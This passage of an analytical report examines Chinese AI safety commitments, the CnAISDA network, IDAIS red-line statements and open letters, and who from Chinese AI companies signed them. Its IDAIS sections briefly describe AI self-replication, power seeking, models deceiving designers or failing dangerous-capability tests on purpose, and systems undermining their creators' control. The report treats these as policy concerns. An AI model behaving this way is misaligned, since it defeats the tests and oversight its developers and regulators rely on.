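Honor, Vivo, Sangfor, Qi An Xin and ZTE signed around the time of the revision, bringing the number of signatories to 22. None of the five is a main developer.

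It is less clear which version the companies signed. AI Frontiers describes the revision as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". CAICT's later account doesn't fit that description very well. It links all 22 signatures to the AIIA text of December 2024, refers to six core commitments when it discusses what companies disclosed, and describes the July framework separately, without listing signatories. In the revised text, the members of CnAISDA "launch" the commitments. The accompanying announcement says CAICT will work with "signatory companies" to implement the new framework, which suggests CAICT expects the existing signatories to follow the revision.

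DeepSeek's supposed absence is therefore poor evidence that it backed away from safety promises. It is also uncertain what every other company promised, because signing the six-part text doesn't prove that a company agreed to the seventh commitment or to the stronger language on misuse.

There is little sign that the commitments or their signatories changed in 2026. CAICT's report, whose cover is dated January 2026, still lists 22 signatories. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter up to 29 October 2026 mention no new version or signatory, although a single company joining might not make a headline. As far as the public record shows, Moonshot and StepFun still have not signed.

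### Could the promises turn into rules?

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. Singer still thinks they have more force than a similar pledge would have in the West, because CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and the ministry guides the AIIA. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an industry self-discipline pledge. He argues that these became the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that pattern holds, companies that sign the commitments are preparing for future regulation.

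The precedent is suggestive, but Singer doesn't trace any clause from the old pledge into the regulations. Officials may already have known what they wanted to regulate and used the pledge to test the wording. In that case, an AIIA text would still help predict regulation without causing it. The distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to take its promises seriously, but it matters more to anyone who hopes that getting companies to sign a better text would produce better rules.

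Some developments since December 2024 support Singer's view. CAICT asked signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, which is more follow-up than a purely ceremonial pledge would need. The industry ministry set up a technical committee on AI standards in the same month as the signing. According to Concordia AI, the committee's draft plan of March 2025 covered governance capabilities, infrastructure, data, and the security of algorithms and models, all of which correspond to parts of the commitments. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, with requirements for organisation, process and prevention, which is close to a technical version of the first commitment. But industry standards in China are recommendations, so this one would be only a step towards a binding rule.

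Other developments fit the argument less well. The rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026 came from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which is separate from the industry ministry. They deal with problems such as emotional dependence, which the 2024 commitments don't cover. Standards on loss of control have also been advancing through a different body, TC260, which announced plans for them in January 2025. The AIIA is one of several sources of Chinese AI rules, and it doesn't appear to be the leading one for the most severe risks.

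Even if Singer is right, regulation built on these commitments would probably require the same things they do, such as safety teams, tests before release and secure data, and leave each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. CAICT may be moving beyond that. In its report, it advises companies to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept and to let those criteria shape their business plans. For now this is only advice, but it is much closer to a Seoul threshold than anything the companies have signed at home.

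National legislation may provide a better test of the argument. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported in July that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was speeding up work on an AI law. If the law requires a designated safety leader and red-teaming, Singer will have a second precedent, one that directly concerns frontier developers.

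## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and what part do companies have in it?

CnAISDA's founding members are eight universities, research institutes and government think tanks. No source shows that any of the companies belongs to it, although the revised domestic commitments of July 2025 came out in the name of "members of" CnAISDA, which could suggest that they do. Companies sign commitments that one of the founding members manages, and some of their staff attend CnAISDA's events as guests. The founder of Zhipu spoke at its launch in Paris, but the organisers introduced him as a professor.

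### How it came about

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Both are government bodies that study severe risks and test frontier models. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which is based on dozens of interviews, Chinese scientists and policy experts with foreign contacts soon wanted a counterpart. The idea came up on a conference panel in Beijing in June 2024. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai began positioning themselves to become China's institute. In September Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

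China was not among the ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), observers wondered whether Chinese bureaucracy had been too slow, whether the organisers had kept China out, or whether officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. In February 2025, CnAISDA appeared on the official list of side events for the Paris summit as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute.

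CnAISDA's founders chose a network over a single new agency, and there are three explanations for this, which may all be true. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua and is CnAISDA's best-known spokesperson, said a network allowed everyone to take part and share information. Singer and colleagues add that the government didn't have to choose among rival institutions. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* gives a less flattering explanation: Chinese institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety, and the government had not decided what it wanted.

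The Chinese name on Zeng's slide (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before safety, while the English name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. But the English usage isn't consistent. Tsinghua's English report on the Paris launch has "China AI Development and Safety Association" in its headline and the other order further down the page. The institutes, rather than companies, chose the name.

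### Eight members, none of them a company

CnAISDA's website listed eight institutions in February 2025: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and CCID, another think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2026, Tsinghua named the same eight as the founders. A company could have joined after the founding, but no source mentions one.

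The association's address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Its website named ten "experts" without explaining their roles. AI Frontiers identifies six people from the site: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT, and Yi Zeng. All six hold posts at member institutions. No source describes a company as an adviser.

CnAISDA has no known corporate funder, and in 2025 it still showed no sign of having its own budget or staff. Singer and colleagues contrast this with Britain's institute, which started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

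Some descriptions do mention industry, but it isn't always clear whom they mean. Fu Ying spoke in Paris of "enterprises" investing in AI safety, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), but she was describing China's wider AI ecosystem. The July 2025 commitments are more confusing. In the preamble, CnAISDA's members promise "industry self-regulation" and adopt the commitments as "our code of conduct", as if they were the developers. However, none of the four bodies that presented the text was a company.

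Companies are linked to CnAISDA through CAICT, which belongs to CnAISDA and also serves as the AIIA's secretariat. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to an announcement reprinted by the security news site Secrss. A company that signs the commitments therefore deals mainly with CAICT, and signing doesn't make it a member of CnAISDA.

CCID is another indirect link to business. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find it in the group and suggest that it may be there to balance the safety experts with an advocate for industrial development. If so, a ministry think tank represents industry in CnAISDA, and it has no obvious reason to pass on what engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot think about loss of control.

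### What government support means

Fu Ying said in February 2025 that China had set up the network with government support. In July, CnAISDA hosted a plenary session at the World AI Conference. Huo Fupeng, who heads the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said there that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI considers this the first public confirmation by an official.

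A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the NDRC might have been the supporting department. Huo's appearance fits their guess but doesn't prove it. He didn't say which department had approved the network, or whether support meant money, a formal mandate or just permission. The NDRC is China's economic planner, so it would be a natural sponsor for a body with "development" in its name.

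It matters more to developers that the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries still make the binding rules on AI. CnAISDA has no known power to inspect a model or delay its release, and DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was a government office. A company could ignore it without breaking the law, but that could be unwise because the group is state-backed and its members advise ministries.

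### The Paris launch

CnAISDA introduced itself at an official side event on 11 February 2025. More than 150 people registered on site and over 140,000 watched online, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue Lan chaired the event and said CnAISDA would represent China in dealings with safety institutes abroad. The other speakers from China were Yao, the Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing, Wei Liang of CAICT, Hu Guodong of an industry ministry laboratory, and Tang Jie.

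Tang founded Zhipu, but the organisers listed him only as a professor in Tsinghua's computer science department. He described five levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence, from pretrained language models to machines with self-perception and consciousness, and placed current systems between the second level (alignment and reasoning) and the third (self-learning). He wanted safety strategies for models, individuals and nations, and steady development that was "safe, controllable, and free of hallucinations". Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are an ordinary product defect, and the organisers' summary of his talk includes no mention of severe risks.

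The summary also has nothing about Zhipu's promise to publish a safety framework by that same summit. Tang may have thought it out of place in a professor's talk. His remarks show what a company founder was willing to tell a foreign audience about safety, but they are not a statement by Zhipu.

The foreign speakers were blunter. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risk, proposed requiring powerful systems to meet safety standards before release, as medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, said that preventing loss of control depended on the countries with the most advanced technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American AI developers, sent a representative under its own name, while Zhipu's founder appeared under his university's name rather than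 his company's.

CnAISDA also distributed an initiative with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. Under the proposals, the United Nations would be the main forum for AI governance, and safety institutes would help run dialogues on shared risks. The proposals also include joint work against terrorist and criminal uses of AI, scientific agreement on red lines, shared safety research, and help for developing countries. The initiative lists companies among the groups that should cooperate and exchange information, but it contains no commitments for them to sign.

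The English version is slightly stronger on the most severe risks. In it, institutions "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese wording (进行预警) means only to give early warning of such systems. The translator may have embellished the phrase. Still, thresholds distinguish the Seoul commitments from the Chinese domestic ones, so a foreign reader could think that CnAISDA had endorsed more than its Chinese text supports.

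Another proposal in the initiative is that the international community should be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. This directly affects developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek, because the Chinese word used for "spread", 分发, means distribution, and publishing weights is a form of distribution. Fu Ying, a retired diplomat, had defended open release to a foreign audience in Paris the day before. She said that China's academics and companies believed openness helped people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that the secrecy around some large companies' models was more worrying. The two positions are compatible if someone can reliably tell which models are too dangerous to release, but the initiative doesn't give anyone that job.

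### Activity since the launch

CnAISDA's next major public appearance was the Shanghai plenary in July 2025. A year later, it organised an evening workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure at the 2026 conference, which more than 70 people attended. They included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and several other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2026).

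The workshop was more technical than the Paris launch. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks and presented Tsinghua's work on automating tests of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards, which would interest any developer that sells abroad.

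Tsinghua's account mentions "enterprises" among the participants but doesn't identify them. They could have been frontier developers, security vendors or foreign firms. Because the discussion was private, a developer may have spoken more openly than usual about severe risks, but outsiders can't verify this.

CnAISDA has not publicised any events since then. Its members have tested models under their own names for years, but there is still no sign that CnAISDA itself has evaluated any.

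### A channel for policy or a seat at the table?

The main reason to take CnAISDA seriously is the people in it. Xue Lan advises China's State Council. Yao has warned of extreme risks in China as well as abroad, telling the 2024 Shanghai conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues believe that such experts are genuinely worried and that the launch gave them more political influence. The official summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025 mentioned unprecedented risks and proposed systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response, which Singer and colleagues see as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leaders.

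That last piece of evidence is weak. Concordia AI identifies the expert who briefed the Politburo as Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and the university is not one of CnAISDA's founding members. Leaders may have become concerned about AI in several ways, and CnAISDA's creation could as easily be a result of that concern as a cause.

On a more sceptical reading, CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China at international meetings. It launched abroad, its website was only in English, and it had no visible staff. Geopolitechs called it a loose network without a secretariat and doubted that listing famous institutions together would achieve much. DigiChina stressed China's wish to be included in international discussions after its exclusion from the San Francisco network. Singer and colleagues accept much of this and suspect that the government backed CnAISDA largely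 because it wanted to take part in global discussions. They also wrote the AI Frontiers commentary that described CnAISDA in October 2025 as more "an engagement platform than a supervision system", so that commentary is not independent support.

The sceptics have the better case so far about the association itself, but their case is weaker for its members. Singer and colleagues predicted that CnAISDA's real influence would come through the institutions and experts whose standing it had raised, and the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since become chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. There is no evidence that CnAISDA got him the job, but a company that meets him at a CnAISDA event is meeting someone who helps write Chinese standards.

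Even CnAISDA's diplomatic role may matter less than it did in early 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. In September, Washington announced that it had agreed with Beijing on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Governments run both the new organisation and the dialogue, and don't need a network of institutes to speak for them. Contact between CnAISDA and American institutions also became harder in March 2025, when the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations it names. The listing doesn't forbid ordinary conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to deter people from talking.

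If CnAISDA is a real way to influence policy, a developer has good reason to send its safety engineers, who could help shape how the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT tests models before those methods become standards. They would also have to be careful, because an engineer who admitted that a model had deceived its testers would be telling people who advise the government. If CnAISDA is mainly a way to take part in international meetings, attending takes a company little effort and gains it some goodwill. Others will also present the company's record for it, as Wei Liang did in Paris when he cited the domestic commitments as proof that industry was responding to AI risks.

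Under either reading, CnAISDA can introduce foreign institutes to the scientists who evaluate Chinese models, but nothing suggests that it can give them access to an unreleased Qwen model or commit Alibaba to delaying one. The institutes would still have to ask Alibaba for those things.

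## What have company leaders and scientists signed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and in open letters?

Four people from the nine main Chinese developers signed statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) between March 2024 and July 2025: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun. All four signed as individuals. Between them, they signed warnings about AI that copies itself, deceives its makers or helps people build weapons of mass destruction. China's domestic commitments contain nothing comparable. Open letters add at least three more signatures from Chinese developers, all connected with Zhipu, including one from the company itself.

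### How a dialogue works

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, which, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs. The forum usually works with a local partner. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the 2025 meeting in Shanghai. All three are founding members of CnAISDA, so Chinese executives who attend a dialogue in China are guests of well-connected domestic institutions as well as a foreign non-profit.

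Participants sign each statement with their job titles beside their names. In London in 2026 they drafted and signed the declaration within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Published accounts of the dialogues don't explain who writes the first draft or what happens when a participant objects to a clause. Signatories accept the consensus text as a whole but may not have wanted every part of it.

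The meetings with Chinese officials and executives are separate and come afterwards. In Beijing, the scientists agreed on their statement on the first day and presented it to senior officials and chief executives on the second. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the Safe AI Forum, names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. Lee heard the statement but is not among its signatories. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic but don't report what the executives thought. After the Shanghai dialogue in 2025, the scientists again met officials and senior executives of Chinese technology companies, none of whom were named.

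### Oxford, October 2023

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces the first statement, which was agreed at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The signatories asked governments to register advanced models and their derivatives, monitor large data centres, track incidents, and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted developers to give the authorities their risk assessments, along with predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are useful because repeated errors would indicate that a developer doesn't understand its own model.

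The signatories also wanted red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system, "including all copies". A company that runs a model only on its own servers could comply, but shutting down every copy of the Chinese developers' open-weight models would be practically impossible because other people have already downloaded them.

The ITU's list of 19 names includes no one from a Chinese company. The closest to Chinese industry is Zhang Ya-Qin, who had already left Baidu for Tsinghua.

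### The five red lines of Beijing, March 2024

The Beijing statement is the most important of the five for company signatures because Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research both signed it. The statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), opens with the possibility of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It then sets out five red lines, a list the signatories describe as incomplete.

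1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. The ban covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability. A company could still use AI to speed up work on its next model, as long as people approved the work and took part in it.

2. Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The statement has no definition of "unduly". An agent that acquired passwords or computing power far beyond what its task required would be a plausible case.

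3. Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The danger here is a person with a helpful model, and the AI doesn't have to do anything against its operator's wishes. Testers would have to judge how much the model adds to what the person could have found in a library or online.

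4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model with this ability crosses the line even if nobody ever uses it for an attack. On the other hand, a model that merely assists a human hacker seems to fall outside the wording.

5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines. This line protects the tests for the others. If a model can recognise a hacking test and fail it on purpose, a reassuring result tells the tester very little.

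Most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a developer could in principle test for those capabilities before release. Only the line on power seeking concerns actions alone. Words such as "substantially" and "consistently" would still need numbers or test procedures, which the signatories wanted scientists to develop before AI posed a real risk of crossing the lines.

Under the enforcement plan, governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether its regulations passed an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would stay within the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. No one is close to producing such a proof for today's large models, so in practice developers would have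 to rely on testing.

The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Nearly everything else in the statement requires governments to act first, but Zhang Peng was one of the few signatories who could have started on this request immediately at his own company.

### Venice, September 2024

In Venice, the participants set out a "Safety Assurance Framework" in a statement that Noema published. Under the framework, frontier developers would have to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that the systems they develop or deploy won't cross red lines such as those from the Beijing dialogue. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the statement, and his company would have to demonstrate this to Chinese authorities.

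The Venice proposal is stricter than a company's promise to test its own models. Suppose a developer runs a hundred tests for dangerous hacking ability and finds nothing. If the regulator had to prove danger, the developer could go ahead. Under the proposal, the developer has to persuade the regulator that the tests were good enough to have caught the problem. The framework also covers development, so the developer may have to do this before it has a product to release.

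The participants expected countries to coordinate through an international body at first, with incentives and penalties such as conditions on market access, and to go further later. They also proposed emergency agreements between states and more funding for research into verification, methods for checking whether a developer's or a government's safety claims are true. Verification is especially relevant to a US–China arrangement because neither side is likely to trust the other's claims.

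### Shanghai, July 2025

The earlier statements were mainly about what AI systems should never be able to do. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Propensity means that a system has some tendency to do this, at least under certain conditions. The statement supports both parts of the claim with examples and case studies.

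The signatories wanted governments to require safety evaluations, red-teaming, and monitoring before and after release. They also proposed "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Finally, they asked for systems that are safe by design, so that developers would no longer have to add safety measures to a finished model.

Zhu Yibo's signature is unusual among those from Chinese developers because he endorsed a factual claim about deception in existing AI, when a general wish for responsible development would have been much easier to sign. But the claim is about "some" systems, so Zhu could accept the evidence about other companies' models without conceding anything about StepFun's own.

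### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, and most of its declaration is about people misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, attackers with few resources and no government backing would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears only at the end, as one of the wider risks ahead.

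The signatories want governments and developers to jointly set capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model that reaches a threshold would have to undergo tests before deployment, and its release would be delayed where necessary. They want a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to establish these duties, which challenges the voluntary approach of both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese domestic ones.

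Such delays need not be permanent. If a Chinese developer found that its new model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in common web browsers, it would first give the model to trusted defenders. They would use it to find and repair as many of those flaws as possible before wider release. With a closed model, the company could then admit users gradually and cut off anyone who abused it. It could do neither with an open-weight model, and the signatories consider delay particularly important for such models.

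The signatories also recommend that developers adopt strong access controls, such as checking users' identities, for models with the most advanced hacking abilities. This is harder to reconcile with open release, because nobody can check the identity of everyone who runs a downloaded model. The signatories don't propose banning the publication of such models' weights, but a developer that followed this recommendation literally would have to keep the weights private, at least for a time.

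To reduce biological risks from open models, the declaration proposes filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If a model never learned the relevant virology, a user who removes its safety training has less to recover. The signatories call this one of the few options available for open-weight releases, but acknowledge that it only slows the spread of dangerous abilities. They also propose graded oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which assign stricter precautions to laboratories with more dangerous pathogens. Authorities would get early access to high-risk models so that developers wouldn't make the most serious judgements alone.

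The Chinese and English versions are equally firm on testing, delay and the legal compact. But the English version puts the economic stakes at "trillions of dollars" and the Chinese version at hundreds of billions. This looks like a translation error, since the Chinese version gives a higher number of lives at risk.

### Which company people signed?

The table includes RealAI, the safety vendor, because its chief executive signed twice, but keeps it apart from the developers.

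| Dialogue | Signatories from Chinese developers | Signatories from Chinese safety vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance | Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI |
| Venice, September 2024 | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu and professor at Tsinghua | None |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun | Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI |
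| London, April 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The Beijing and Venice entries are the best supported, because personal profiles on the dialogues' own page confirm them. The names of Zhu and Tian in the Shanghai entry come from a mirrored copy of the IDAIS website. The Beijing list also includes Edward Tian Suning, an investor who chairs AsiaInfo Group, which is not one of the main AI developers.

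The incomplete list of signatories is most frustrating for the London declaration, which bears directly on the release of open models. The text of Tsinghua University's reports names four academics as signatories: Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell. Signing would be a notable concession for someone at DeepSeek or Moonshot, but the reports neither mention nor rule out a signature from either company.

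Chinese developers were better represented than American ones at the first four dialogues. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, was the only employee of a leading American developer among the signatories, although Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, also signed in Shanghai. This does not show that Chinese companies care more about severe risks, because two of the meetings took place in China and the organisers mostly invite scientists. Li Hang is a fellow of several scientific societies and Tang is a professor, so they may have attended mainly as researchers.

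Tian Tian is the only person from a Chinese AI company who signed more than once. The four developer signatories each signed only one statement, so their signatures cannot be used to track how their views changed as the statements did.

### Open letters

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One Chinese signatory, Zhang Ya-Qin, had an industry background but signed as a Tsinghua professor. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed.

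The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, is much more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Beijing red lines would let a company build a more capable system if it could show that the system stayed within limits. Under the superintelligence statement, the company would have to wait for broad scientific consensus and strong public support, however good its own evidence was.

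Zhang Peng signed it, and he is the only chief executive listed as a signatory in a Future of Life Institute record covering eight leading developers. Six people at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had also signed, but none of them were corporate leaders. The institute found no signatures from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI. The record doesn't cover the other Chinese developers.

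Zhang's signature is perhaps the most surprising from any Chinese executive. In Paris, Zhipu's other founder-scientist, Tang, had described a path to artificial general intelligence that ended in machine consciousness, whereas Zhang, the company's chief executive, supported a halt before AI surpassed humans. Still, the prohibition wouldn't have interrupted Zhipu's existing business. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed too, as Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported. The Chinese press also covered the issue, and in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Yi Zeng discussed the letter with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

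The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is the only open letter that a Chinese developer has signed as a company. Its website lists Z.ai, Zhipu's international name, among more than 90 signatory organisations, and Tang Jie also signed as an individual. The list does not include the other eight Chinese developers, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It is unclear when Z.ai signed, but its position after the roughly alphabetical first part of the list suggests that it joined after the launch.

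The signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They want every provider of advanced AI to be "accountable to shared thresholds", so Zhipu has publicly asked governments to limit companies like itself. Zhipu doesn't specify those limits by signing, because the campaign deliberately endorses no particular red lines. The campaign does offer examples, including bans on AI that replicates itself without permission and on AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The surveillance ban would be awkward for a Chinese company to promote at home, but signing the call doesn't require it to.

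In July 2026, employees of American developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Coverage of the letter mentions nobody from a Chinese company, and MLex's headline, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, attributes it to US employees. However, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July did so anonymously, so it is uncertain whether any signatory works for a Chinese company (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list).

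The absence of Chinese signatures from this letter means very little, because it was a request to Washington, and a Chinese executive who publicly lobbied the American government to slow down AI would look ridiculous in both countries. OpenAI's response is still a useful comparison for the Chinese signatures. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, records that the company issued its own statement of support for developing such tools, so readers don't have to guess its position from its chief scientist's signature. There is no sign of a similar statement from ByteDance after Li Hang signed in Beijing, or from StepFun after Zhu signed in Shanghai.

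### What does a personal signature show about a company?

A personal signature shows that someone with influence in a company has seen a specific warning and was willing to be publicly associated with it. This evidence is fairly strong for Zhang Peng. As chief executive, he decides what his company builds and can't easily separate his public views from its reputation. He also signed two texts about severe risks, more than a year apart, so it is unlikely that he signed by accident or had never considered the subject.

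The evidence is weaker for Li Hang. ByteDance is a very large company, and its head of research could fully agree with the Beijing statement without having any authority over model releases. There is no evidence that ByteDance's management approved his signature or knew about it. It is also unclear whether Tang Jie was representing Zhipu or his university. IDAIS listed him first as Zhipu's chief scientist, but five months later the organisers of the CnAISDA launch introduced him only as a professor.

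Unlike personal signatures, corporate commitments can help build a minimum standard across an industry, which is why the Carnegie Endowment values them, even though they are no substitute for regulation. If Zhang left Zhipu, his support for a ban on superintelligence would go with him, but the company's promises at Seoul would remain. Zhipu's signature on the Red Lines list falls somewhere in between, because Zhipu signed as a company but the text calls for government action and gives the company nothing to carry out.

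Missing signatures are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek may never have been invited to IDAIS. But organisations of sufficient standing can ask to join the Red Lines campaign through a public form, so the lack of an invitation doesn't explain well why DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others are absent there. They may never have considered signing.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who also signed the Shanghai statement, work at CAICT, which manages the domestic commitments, and hold positions in the AIIA. The statement warned about AI systems that undermine human control and came from a meeting that ended on 25 July 2025. The next day, CAICT presented revised commitments that no longer included the phrase "uncontrollable elements". The revised text was presumably finished before the dialogue, so the statement had little chance of influencing it. But two officials who help run the commitments signed this warning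 while their own institution published a text without it, so Zhu Yibo's signature on the same statement is a weak guide to what StepFun does with its models.

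## What do companies say about safety at the World AI Conference?

The 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai the day after the IDAIS meeting there ended. Company leaders at WAIC talk mostly about what AI can do, what it costs and who will be able to use it. Most warnings there about loss of control or weapons come from scientists, officials and foreign guests. However, the evidence on companies is uneven, because MiniMax published a transcript of its founder's keynote in 2025, while press reports reduce most other executives' remarks to a sentence or two.

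### How the conference fits together

WAIC begins with an opening ceremony for political leaders and invited guests. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, spoke at the ceremony in 2024 and 2025, and Xi Jinping spoke in 2026. Several ministries back the main forum, which follows as an extension of the ceremony. In 2025, the first day also included two plenary sessions, one on scientific frontiers and one on development and safety. China hosts a ministerial meeting alongside these events. More than 30 countries and international organisations joined it in 2025, according to Concordia AI.

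The organisers planned more than 140 smaller forums for 2026, with over 1,400 invited speakers, according to Yicai Global's *Over 300 AI Products to Make Their Global Debut at WAIC*. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, which was fewer than one in six of that year's forums.

Most companies spend their time at the exhibition, which in 2026 had 1,117 exhibitors and 100,000 square metres of floor space, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). It is a place to do business. One hall in 2025 had matchmaking events, private meetings and more than 200 procurement lists, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2025 to showcase global AI innovation in Shanghai* (2025). In 2026, the leaders' speeches took place in a separate building across the street, as Samm Sacks noted for DigiChina.

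Executives who speak at WAIC have customers, investors, regulators and foreign visitors in the audience, so their speeches are hard to classify as domestic or international. With that audience, they also have good commercial reasons to talk about products.

### 2024: a safety forum without Chinese developers

The best-documented safety event at WAIC 2024 is the forum on frontier safety that Concordia AI hosted in Shanghai on 5 July. Concordia AI lists 26 speakers, excluding its own moderators, and 11 of them were from abroad. Only one speaker, Irene Solaiman, worked for a company. She was head of global policy at Hugging Face, an American firm that hosts open models. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum represented American frontier companies, but no speaker represented Chinese developers.

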